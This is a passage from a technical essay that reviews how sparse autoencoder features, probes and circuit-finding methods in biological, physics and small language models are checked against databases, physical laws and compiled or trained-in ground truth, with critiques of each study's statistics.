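Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to minimise the squared error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². The limit of 32 favours directions that help rebuild many different inputs. Without it, a small error would be too easy to achieve, because 4,608 directions can rebuild any list of 1,152 numbers in infinitely many ways.

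SAEs can also set the limit in other ways. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes an SAE that keeps only the largest strengths across a whole batch of DNA positions, so some positions can have more active features than others. Another common method adds to the error a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, which pushes weak features to zero.

None of these rules uses biological labels, so when an SAE feature matches a known concept, it isn't because someone trained it to.

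### Matching features to protein annotations

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small version of the protein model ESM-2. They used Swiss-Prot as ground truth, a database that labels parts of proteins, such as binding sites and domains (stretches with a particular structure or function). They tested each feature against 433 concepts.

One feature is active at just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains and nowhere else. Its precision, the share of its active positions that have the right label, is a perfect 1. But these domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall, the share of labelled positions where it is active, is only 0.011. F1, the usual way to combine the two, would be about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count recall by domain:

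precision = correctly active amino acids / all active amino acids

recall = domains with at least one correctly active amino acid / all domains

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The feature is active in all 45 tyrosine recombinase domains in the test set, so its recall and F1 both rise to 1.

This avoids penalising a feature that recognises only one part of a domain. However, Simon and Zou counted any F1 above 0.5 as a match, which can give some features the wrong name. Three features matched the barrel-shaped part of a family of bacterial receptors, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first was specific to those receptors. The other two also responded to similar barrels in other proteins, so naming them after the receptors would be a mistake.

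Testing 10,240 features against 433 concepts at five activation thresholds gives about 22 million combinations at each layer, and some will match by luck. Simon and Zou guarded against this by choosing matches on one set of 25,000 proteins and scoring them again on another 25,000. They don't mention keeping related proteins in the same set, so the second test may have been easier than it looks.

In the best layer, 2,548 features passed both times, compared with at most 46 single neurons. There are 32 times as many features as neurons, so the gap is smaller in proportional terms, with 25% of features passing against 14% of neurons. The features also covered up to 143 concepts, compared with 15 for neurons, though having more features gives more chances to match.

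The best evidence that luck doesn't explain the result comes from a control in which Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new SAEs with the same number of features. Hundreds of these features matched single amino acids, which are already in the input, but none matched the more complex biological concepts. By contrast, the automatic explanation scores described earlier often failed to distinguish trained language models from random ones.

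Some apparent false positives came from gaps in Swiss-Prot. One feature responded to a short pattern called a Nudix box in a protein where Swiss-Prot doesn't label one but another database, InterPro, does. Rechecking only the false positives can't give a fair correction because it can only raise the score. A researcher would also need to check a random sample of the hits scored as correct against Swiss-Prot.

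Simon and Zou also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe 1,200 features and use the descriptions to predict how active each feature would be on new proteins. The predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the actual activity. But how well a feature's description predicted its activity was almost unrelated to how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot (a correlation of 0.11), so selecting "interpretable" features by one measure would give a rather different set than selecting by the other.

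In collagen-like proteins, the amino acid glycine appears at every third position. Simon and Zou used this pattern to test whether features causally affect ESM-2's predictions. When they strengthened features for the pattern at a single glycine, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places later. Features for glycine in general changed the prediction only where they were strengthened. This is good evidence for those few features, but little evidence about the thousands of others.

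### Features in Evo 2

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report SAE features that correspond to several kinds of biological structure. Some mark the boundaries between exons, which a cell keeps when it processes a gene's RNA, and introns, which it cuts out. Others match transcription factor motifs, or the helices and sheets of the protein that a stretch of DNA encodes. One responds to prophages, viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA.

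Goodfire scored many of these features with the domain-level F1 from InterPLM. It trained SAEs on several layers and focused on layer 26 because that layer had the most interesting biological features on first inspection. Choosing a layer this way is sensible for finding good features, but it means the scores come from a favourable layer, and another layer could score much worse.

*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, independently tested the prophage feature on every genome in its test set. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in regions unrelated to prophages. Someone who had seen only the clean genomes would therefore trust it too much. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network classifier based on Evo 2. That is impressive for a feature that nobody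 trained to find prophages.

### A single-cell atlas

Kendiukhov trained SAEs on all 18 layers of Geneformer and all 12 layers of scGPT, another single-cell model, and got 107,052 active features in total. The paper describes Geneformer's features as "at least 82,525 biological concepts" in 1,152 dimensions. This number mostly reflects how many features Kendiukhov gave each SAE. Eighteen SAEs with 4,608 features each have 82,944 features, and all but 419 of them were active at least once. Each layer also has its own 1,152 dimensions, and the same concept can appear at many layers.

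To name a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and tested whether they overlapped with groups of genes in five databases. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 10,000 genes belong to a pathway. A random set of 20 genes would include four or more from the pathway about once in 25,000 tries, and five or more about once in 800,000. If the researcher tests 5,000 such groups and only this pathway stands out, an overlap of five is still significant after the usual correction for multiple tests, but an overlap of four isn't.

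By this standard, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's matched at least one group, with individual layers ranging from 29% to 59%. The correction accounts for the number of groups, but the test still compares each feature with genes picked at random. Genes in the same pathway tend to be active in the same cells, so simply clustering the raw measurements would also produce many matches. Running the same test on those clusters, and on features from a Geneformer with random weights, would show how many of the matches depend on what Geneformer learned.

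Kendiukhov also removed 50 well-matched features from layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time. For the median feature, predictions for genes in the matching group changed 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. Some of this difference is expected, since removing a feature should mainly affect the genes where it was active. In scGPT the median ratio was 0.98, which shows no sign of specificity. Kendiukhov attributes this to a technical problem with the test, which had to give every gene the same made-up activity level.

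### Links between features

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, tested how features affect each other by removing one feature, running the rest of the network, and recording a link to each feature in later layers that changed consistently. Among links where both features had a database match, 52.9% shared at least one term in the main Geneformer experiment, and 53.0% did in scGPT.

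Kendiukhov calls the Geneformer figure far above chance but doesn't calculate the chance rate. He started from the 30 features at each layer with the best database matches, and some of these match many terms. A "nervous system development" feature and an "endosome organization" feature share 142 terms. If the first feature in a link had 100 of 2,000 possible terms and the second had eight, they would share at least one by chance about a third of the time. Reconnecting the same features at random and counting shared terms again would give a proper baseline.

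The percentage also depends on the SAE. It rose to 68.8% when Kendiukhov kept the same model and cells but used SAEs trained on a wider range of tissues. The comparison isn't exact, because the new SAEs covered only four layers, but it would still be risky to treat either figure as a property of Geneformer itself.

The two models shared 1,142 links between biological processes, compared with about 107 expected from shuffled labels. The agreement isn't due to chance, but both models learned from human cells in which the same genes tend to be active together, and that alone could produce many of the shared links.

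### The features that selection left out

Starting from the best-matched features makes results easier to interpret, but it guarantees that every feature traced will look like known biology. A follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), traced all 4,065 features at layer 5 that were active often enough to study and found about 1.39 million links. Eight of the 20 features with the most links had no database match.

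The most connected features were unlabelled about as often as the rest. Of all the traced features, 46% had no match, so we would expect about nine of any 20 to lack one. This gives little reason to think that the most important features are especially likely to represent unknown biology.

The selection bias is still a problem, because the earlier method could never have chosen any of those eight features, however much they affected the network. It also couldn't have estimated what share of Geneformer's processing corresponds to known biology, because it had excluded everything else in advance. Studying a language model using only features with clear names would have the same limitations.

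The full map used only 20 cells per feature instead of 200, which Kendiukhov notes makes small effects harder to detect. The small sample also makes some false links likely, since random variation between 20 cells can look like a consistent effect.

Another experiment in the paper shows how naming features by correlation can mislead. Kendiukhov took 14 features that were more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones, and strengthened each in immature cells. The name "maturity features" would suggest that this moves the model's output towards a mature cell. On average, the output moved that way for five features and the opposite way for nine, though the changes were tiny and may not matter much biologically.

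### Do these models learn which genes control which?

Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer has learned which transcription factors control which genes, because matching groups of related genes doesn't establish this. The test used data from cells in which experimenters had turned down one gene at a time. If Geneformer had learned a factor's targets, turning down the factor should change features associated with those targets.

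Of 100 genes tested, 92 changed at least one feature when turned down. But of the 48 transcription factors among them, only three (6%) changed features that matched their known targets. Kendiukhov had set 30% as the threshold for success.

SAEs trained on more tissues raised the number to five of 48. None of the original three was among them, which suggests that most of these successes were luck. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer, not the SAEs. The control doesn't fully establish this, because it changed the SAEs' training data but kept their design. The test was also weak because each factor had only 20 cells and changed two or three features on average, and because the database of targets is incomplete. Running the same procedure on a model known to contain regulatory relationships, perhaps one trained on simulated cells, would show whether the procedure can detect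 them.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Kendiukhov used the links between features to predict whether turning down one gene would raise or lower another. The predictions were right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Even that small advantage may not be real, because removing the first feature weakened the second in about 80% of Geneformer's links, so most of the predictions would be "lower". If 60% of the genes did go down, randomly guessing "lower" 80% of the time would be right 56% of the time. Only 36 of 599 genes had predicted targets that were significantly more likely to respond, and about 30 would pass that test by chance.

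Kendiukhov had earlier found that simple baselines using single-gene information predicted the effects of such experiments better than Geneformer's attention did, with scores of 0.81 to 0.88 against 0.70. The most likely explanation is that these models have learned which genes are active together but little about which ones control the others. That would be unsurprising, since they were trained on snapshots of cells and not on experiments that changed one gene at a time. A tool that reported a regulatory network in Geneformer would therefore probably be wrong about the model, even if every relationship it reported was true in real cells.

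### Enstrophy in a fluid model

In physics, a researcher can calculate the right answer exactly instead of looking it up in a database. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, studied Walrus, a model trained on simulations of 19 kinds of physical system, from plasmas to sound waves. They chose shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds and often curl into whorls. They trained an SAE with 22,528 features on a middle layer of Walrus.

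They compared the features with enstrophy, which measures how much a fluid is swirling. If *u* and *v* are the fluid's horizontal and vertical speeds, the local spin, or vorticity, is:

*ω* = ∂*v*/∂*x* − ∂*u*/∂*y*

Enstrophy is the square of this, added up over the whole fluid:

enstrophy = ∫ *ω*² d*A*

If every part of the fluid spins twice as fast, the enstrophy is four times as large.

For each time step in one simulation, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald calculated the enstrophy and each feature's total activity. The strongest rank correlation between a feature's activity and enstrophy was 0.85. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and recalculated the correlations, which gave a threshold of 0.30. About 10% of features exceeded this threshold according to the paper's text, but a figure caption gives 6%. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that enstrophy doesn't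 single out particular features very well.

Shuffling the time steps isn't a fair comparison here. Enstrophy changes smoothly over time, and many features probably do too. Two smooth series can easily drift in the same direction for unrelated reasons, but shuffling one of them destroys its drift. If each series has 100 steps and a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring steps, then by a standard approximation, comparing them is only about as informative as comparing five independent pairs of values. Correlations well above 0.30 would then be common between unrelated series.

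This simulation has a more basic problem. Nothing stirs the fluid from outside, and in two dimensions that means enstrophy can only fall. If *ν* is the viscosity, then:

rate of change of enstrophy = −2*ν* ∫ |∇*ω*|² d*A*

The right-hand side is never positive, so enstrophy never rises. A rank correlation uses only the order of values, so correlating the feature with a quantity that always falls gives the same result as correlating it with the time steps in reverse. The correlation of 0.85 therefore means that the feature tended to be most active early and to fade as the simulation ran. The fluid's kinetic energy also falls throughout, so it would give the same correlation, as would the enstrophy of an unrelated simulation of this kind.

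A better test would compare many simulations at the same time step and check whether those with more enstrophy also have more feature activity. Elapsed time would then be the same for all of them, so it couldn't produce a correlation. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald report a best correlation of 0.88 across all their simulations. This is more promising, but if they pooled the time steps, the decline of both quantities over time could still account for much of it.

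They also looked at where in the fluid the features were active. At time step 15, the top ten features had very similar patterns in two simulations with different viscosities, and one feature filled the same columns in both. The resemblance mostly disappeared later in the simulations. The features may have stopped tracking the same thing, or the two flows may have looked more alike at the start. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald do not claim that Walrus represents enstrophy, and they say that the SAE or their way of ranking features could have caused the confusing results.

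### Databases and physical quantities as answer keys

The four networks had very different shares of matched features, but so did the standards for a match.

| Network | Features per layer | Answer key | What counted as a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 10,240 | Swiss-Prot | Domain-level F1 above 0.5 | Up to 25% |
| Geneformer | 4,608 | Five gene databases | Top 20 genes overlap with a known group | 45–59% |
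| scGPT | 2,048 | Five gene databases | Top 20 genes overlap with a known group | 29–34% |
| Walrus | 22,528 | Enstrophy | Rank correlation above 0.30 | 6% or 10% |

A feature has to pick out the right parts of a protein to match Swiss-Prot, whereas a few related genes among its top 20 are enough to match a gene database. The results therefore don't show that SAEs work better on Geneformer than on ESM-2.

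Missing database entries lower an SAE's score, while thousands of overlapping terms raise it by giving vague features many chances to match. Nobody knows whether the two effects cancel out.

Anyone with the simulation can calculate enstrophy at every step, so it has no missing entries. But it rises and falls with other quantities, so a feature that tracks one of them will seem to track the rest. In physics, a researcher can create cases where these quantities differ. For example, if two flows made of regular whorls have the same total kinetic energy, but the whorls in one are half as wide, that flow has four times the enstrophy. A feature that tracks enstrophy should respond very differently to the two flows, while one that tracks energy should respond about the same to both.

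## Testing whether a model has learned a physical law

Physicists know the exact equations for a planet, a pendulum or the fluid that Walrus models, and they can simulate as many new cases as they like. They can still look for the wrong calculation inside a particular network, because there is often more than one correct way to predict the same motion.

### The inductive bias probe

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them, then:

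*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits goes beyond Kepler in the same way. Their test looks at the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data leave several ways open. It has five steps:

1. Choose the state that the law depends on. For a planet and its star, this is their relative position, relative velocity and masses.
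2. Make up many small datasets in which each answer depends only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
3. Train a fresh copy of the network further on each dataset, and record its answers for new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, calculate how similar the answers are across all the datasets.
5. Do the same for an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state, and compare the two.

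If *m_D*(*x*) is the network's answer for input *x* after training on dataset *D*, the similarity of two inputs is:

*I*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) = −average over *D* of [*m_D*(*xᵢ*) − *m_D*(*xⱼ*)]²

If a network generalises from the state, the similarity it assigns to any two inputs should match the oracle's. Plotting the network's similarities against the oracle's would then give a 45-degree line.

Like other behavioural tests, this one could serve as an independent reference for probes and SAEs. But it tests only what the network relies on when it learns a new task. A network could use a planet's velocity to predict its next position and still ignore velocity when learning another task.

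### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the next position (R² above 0.9999). Yet it did poorly on the inductive bias probe, giving similar answers for orbits with very different states and failing to do so when the states were very similar.

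They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to summarise its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three didn't include distance. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

The five formulas are good evidence that the network hadn't learned Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had learned five other laws. When predictions are poor, a search for the best formula will fit their errors, which differ from sample to sample.

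The network also had practically no way to work out a planet's mass from the positions in its training data, although the force depends on that mass and the oracle received it. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier star, and the simulation left out the pull between planets.

Two of the paper's other experiments largely avoid this problem. In the first, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in our solar system so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the planet's mass. The predictions were still poor. In the second, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the relative sizes of the two orbits should reveal the mass ratio. That network also did badly, and its formula was *F* ∝ *m*₁/*eʳ*.

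Experiments with the board game Othello hint at what such networks learn instead. Transformers trained on lists of moves nearly always suggest legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained them on new tasks that depended on the board, they were no better than untrained ones at giving the same answer for the same board. Networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. Another network, used to reconstruct the board, often got pieces wrong but the set of legal moves right. A tool that looked for the whole board in these networks might miss some squares because the networks hadn't tracked them.

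### Kepler's description and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the training to find out why the force hadn't emerged. They first looked at how the original network received positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so it started with no information about which bins were adjacent. When they used a linear probe to read the coordinates from the trained network's token embeddings, the R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters.

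In small experiments on one-dimensional waves, the probe's error depended on the number of bins, *V*, and the number of training tokens, *D*:

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplied the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divided it by about 2.2. More data helped much less at larger scales, but using fewer bins still helped a lot.

Liu and colleagues probably overstate the problem when they call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning the force. The same network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have had more precise information about them than a linear probe could find in the embeddings.

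They then gave networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This removed the need to learn a map, but when a network predicted a long stretch of orbit from its own earlier predictions, small errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust, and with the right amount of noise it predicted orbits better than the token version at every dataset size tested.

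A network trained this way on 100 past positions still didn't represent the force precisely, but it did when its input was cut to the last two positions. The table shows the approximate R² of linear probes at the best layer for each quantity.

| Quantity | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

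Two positions are enough for a short step by Newton's method. If **r**ₙ is the planet's position at step *n*, *M* is the star's mass and Δ*t* is the time between steps, then:

**r**ₙ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₙ − **r**ₙ₋₁ − *GM*Δ*t*² **r**ₙ / |**r**ₙ|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends its path towards the star. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. Liu and colleagues think using the force shows deeper understanding, but the networks with longer inputs made more accurate predictions.

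Shortening the input wouldn't fix the original network so easily. Liu and colleagues used the same value of *GM* for every orbit, but the stars in the earlier study had masses from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's, so a network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly the star pulls. Half of the earlier sequences also recorded positions six months apart, and the formula above would be useless for such large steps, since the closest planets in that study, at 0.3 times the Earth's distance from the sun, would orbit a sun-like star in about two months.

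The probes also show only what the networks encode. With *GM* fixed, the force depends only on the planet's position, which the network receives directly, so a probe might score quite well even on a network with random weights. To test which method a network uses, a researcher could give the simulated planet a sudden push. A network that works from the last two positions should soon predict the new orbit correctly, while one that fits an ellipse to the whole history should make errors until the positions from before the push drop out of its input.

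Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force are both correct, so a researcher calibrating a probe could use either as the answer key. Suppose the researcher tests a sound probe on the network with 100 positions and uses force. The probe scores 0.9, and the researcher may conclude that the probe is slightly unreliable, when the network mainly represents something else. With the ellipse as the answer key, the same probe would score 0.998.

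### Three ways to predict an oscillator

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, had already compared several correct methods on a simpler system, a weight bouncing on a spring. Without friction, if *x* is its position, *v* its velocity and *ω* the rate of oscillation, the exact next step is:

*xₙ₊₁* = *xₙ* cos(*ω*Δ*t*) + (*vₙ*/*ω*) sin(*ω*Δ*t*)

*vₙ₊₁* = *vₙ* cos(*ω*Δ*t*) − *ωxₙ* sin(*ω*Δ*t*)

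The four numbers that multiply *xₙ* and *vₙ* form a table called the matrix exponential. A network could calculate them, or it could use one of two standard approximations. A Taylor expansion builds up the same step from a series of smaller corrections, and a linear multistep method combines several earlier steps. Each method needs its own intermediate quantity, so Kantamneni and colleagues looked for those quantities in 25 small transformers:

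| Test | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² for reading the quantity from the activations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between its encoding and the network's accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variation in activations it explains | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that still beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

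The intervention replaced a layer's activations with ones rebuilt from the intermediate quantity alone, to test whether the network could still predict the motion.

All three quantities could be read from the networks, but the multistep and Taylor quantities were probably by-products of the matrix exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues made artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, and the other two quantities scored about the same on the first and third tests as they had in the real networks. This is expected because all three depend on the same two numbers, *ω* and Δ*t*. The same check is easy to use whenever several explanations seem to fit.

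The list of candidates wasn't complete, though. For a frictionless spring, there is another exact rule that doesn't use velocity:

*xₙ₊₁* = 2cos(*ω*Δ*t*) *xₙ* − *xₙ₋₁*

The number 2cos(*ω*Δ*t*) is the sum of two entries in the matrix exponential, so a network that used this rule would also seem to encode part of the matrix. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that the networks may also use other methods. Their results were much weaker with friction, where the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variation in the activations. Their conclusion therefore applies only to the frictionless case.

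A network's design can rule out some candidates in advance. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, point out that attention takes a weighted average of past inputs, with weights that can't be negative. A single attention head on its own therefore can't add one past position and subtract another, as the velocity-free rule often requires. In systems where the network saw only some of the variables, they also found that attention could combine past measurements to stand in for the missing ones. A network might therefore have all the information it needs without a separate "velocity" for a probe to find.

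Later work has tested use more directly. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state and could read the pendulum's energy from its activations with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the energy reading with one from a different state, ran the network for one step, and calculated:

*τ* = correlation between the change in output and the difference in energy

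For the next state, *τ* was −0.01, and Liao and Cao report that the intervention changed the prediction no more than altering a random direction did. This comparison is needed because *τ* could be near zero despite a real effect, since extra energy would push the prediction left or right depending on the direction of the swing. The network can predict the next state from the angle and speed without calculating energy, which stays constant as the pendulum swings.

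Liao and Cao then trained a new output on the same frozen activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, and *τ* rose to 0.97. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. I would draw a more modest conclusion from this experiment. The new output had to depend on energy, so the result mainly confirms that the intervention can detect such dependence when it exists. This makes the negative result for the original output much more convincing.

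The pattern also appeared in Poseidon-B, a fluid model with 158 million parameters. Energy and a second quantity were readable from its central layer with an R² of 0.92, but *τ* for the next state was only 0.06. A causal tool would therefore be right to report that energy isn't used here, even though physics textbooks use energy to describe the system.

### What an ideal predictor would believe

For some artificial data, researchers can calculate what information a perfect predictor would need. Suppose a machine repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three places in the cycle a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so there is now a 2/3 chance that a random digit comes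 next and a 1/3 chance that the fixed 0 does. If the second digit is also a 1, it must be the random digit, so the fixed 0 comes next.

These probabilities are the reader's belief state. If *η* is the list of current probabilities and *T*⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of printing symbol *x* while moving from each place to each other place, the updated belief is:

*η′* = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾)

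With three hidden places, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on a process whose beliefs form a fractal in such a triangle. A linear formula recovered the fractal from the network's 64 activations. The formula also worked on the 80% of inputs they had held out, and it failed when they shuffled which belief went with which input. The pattern became clearer as training went on, so it wasn't just an effect of the network's design.

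A second process was a harder test, because several of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol and differ only in what they predict later. Distances between the network's representations followed distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. However, Shai and colleagues couldn't find the full pattern in any single layer and had to combine the activations from all of them, so a tool that read one layer at a time would have missed it. They also mention a transformer built by hand that solves this task perfectly without a linear version of the pattern, so even an ideal predictor needn't contain a pattern that the linear formula can find.

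The ideal beliefs can also be the wrong ground truth for part of a network. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found a different fractal partway through a one-layer transformer, after attention but before the final processing. The ideal update processes the symbols in order, but attention processes them in parallel and adds up a separate correction for each one. In the machine above, adding separate corrections for two 1s gives only a 2/3 chance that the fixed 0 comes next, instead of certainty. They worked out the pattern that this restricted update should produce, and it closely matched the intermediate activations. A tool that read those activations accurately would therefore have been marked wrong if it were scored against the ideal beliefs.

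Two lossless descriptions of the same beliefs can have different geometries. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into one stream of symbols. Storing one probability for every combination of hidden states takes 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately takes ten, and the trained network used about ten.

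The choice changes the RDM. For example, a network might encode the sides of two hidden coins with certainty. If it has one dimension for each combination of sides, all four combinations are equally far apart, but if it represents the coins separately, combinations that differ in both coins are 1.4 times as far apart as those that differ in one. RSA could therefore give a low score to a network that fully encoded both coins, only because the researcher had calculated the distances from the other description.

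None of this showed whether the networks use their beliefs, a question Shai and colleagues had left open in 2024. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beliefs in feedback*, using data from two simulated agents that respond to each other. They could read the beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. When they replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to the prediction implied by the new belief. They could not steer some of the other processes they tried as well as this.

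In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) first tested a search based on SAE features on a small network with five known processes. The search recovered all five without labels, though only with an average R² of 0.61. Levinson then applied it to the language model Gemma-2-9B, where the answer is unknown, and found 13 candidate groups of features. Five passed a test of whether the group's combined pattern predicted the next word better than any single feature did, and none of three randomly assembled groups passed. Three random groups are too few to show much, because all three would fail about a quarter of the time even if random groups passed as often as the candidate groups.

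### Distances in networks trained on tokens

Raju, who ran the DNA shuffling experiment described earlier, also trained small networks on simulated physics to test how the training objective affects geometry. One dataset came from the Lorenz system, a simplified three-equation model of moving air in which tiny initial differences grow until two trajectories are unrelated. The networks received each value as one of 256 tokens. One version predicted the next token and the other predicted its value as a number, with everything else kept the same.

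Raju added noise to 1% of the positions in each sequence and used a Procrustes measure to see how much this distorted the embeddings. With number prediction instead of token prediction, the distortion fell from 0.072 to 0.0085 for a network combining attention with another way of processing sequences, and from 0.096 to 0.034 for a plain transformer.

The likely reason is that token prediction penalises all wrong answers equally. If the true value is in bin 100, a network is penalised as much for predicting bin 101 as for predicting bin 200. Number prediction penalises the second error far more, so training favours representations that place neighbouring values close together.

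Using more tokens didn't help much. When Raju grouped the values into learned categories, distortion was lowest with 64 categories, at 0.073. It rose to 0.105 with 1,024, even though the larger set described the values far more accurately. A little noise can more easily push a value into the next category when the categories are narrower. Raju also fits a formula in which distortion falls as the number of categories grows, which is hard to reconcile with this rise.

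This distortion measure tests how stable the embeddings are under noise. It doesn't compare them with the true state of the Lorenz system, so the result doesn't show that the number-predicting networks represented the physics more accurately. The token-predicting networks had learned the dynamics well. For these networks, small differences grew at an estimated rate of 0.036 to 0.038, compared with a true value of 0.037.

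A network trained on tokens can follow a physical system closely even though the distances between its representations are much more sensitive to noise than those in a network trained on numbers. If RSA finds only a weak match with the true distances, the training objective may be part of the reason. A tool that relies on distances could also do well on networks that predict numbers and worse on language models, which predict tokens. Raju cautions against applying the result to natural language, since language has no exact continuous quantities to preserve. A researcher could test whether the objective matters for a particular tool by running the tool on both versions of the Lorenz networks and comparing its error rates.

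## Language models with a built-in or planted answer

When researchers train a network on physics, they know the law but still have to find out whether the network learned it. They can reduce this uncertainty by building the answer into a network's weights, planting a trait through training, or measuring how the network's behaviour changes when they edit its input.

### Programs compiled into weights

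Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. One program computes, at each position in a string, the share of letters so far that are x. For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to each position.

Tracr represents the program as a graph of steps, lists the values each step can take, and translates each step separately. Steps that work on one position at a time, such as marking an x, become ordinary neurons, while steps that combine positions, such as averaging, become attention heads. Tracr then arranges these parts in layers, gives every variable its own dimensions in the activations, and writes out the weights. This network's activations have 14 dimensions, with 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the running share.

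Most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, which makes it look very different from a trained one. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a compression of their activations into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting network kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. It seems to have stored each item's destination as a single number instead of in a separate dimension for each possible position. The original program therefore no longer described exactly how the compressed network worked. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for interpretability methods.

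Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. Their method runs the network on one input, *b*, but gives one part the activations it would have on another input, *s*. The training has two main requirements:

- If the part belongs to the circuit, the output must match what the program gives after the same swap.
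- If the part doesn't belong to the circuit, the output must still be the correct answer for *b*.

An earlier version of the method lacked the second requirement, and parts outside the intended circuit often affected the output.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare ways of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, hadn't shown a clear difference.

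Training may have caused some of that gap. Gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right result. A method based on integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC, while its plain-gradient version did poorly. The molecule networks with capped outputs showed the same pattern, so plain-gradient methods might do better on ordinary networks.

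### A language model with known active units

Gupta and colleagues didn't test SAEs because each of their networks does only one small task. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model that suits SAEs better. It learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories by GPT-4. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active stay on for each word. If *aᵢ* is the activity of neuron *i* and **v***ᵢ* is the direction it adds to the activations, then:

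output of the neurons = Σ *aᵢ* **v***ᵢ*, summed over the eight active neurons

An SAE assumes exactly this structure, and here researchers can read the true directions from the weights. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the middle layer with the correct settings of 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For each neuron, they found the SAE feature with the most similar direction.

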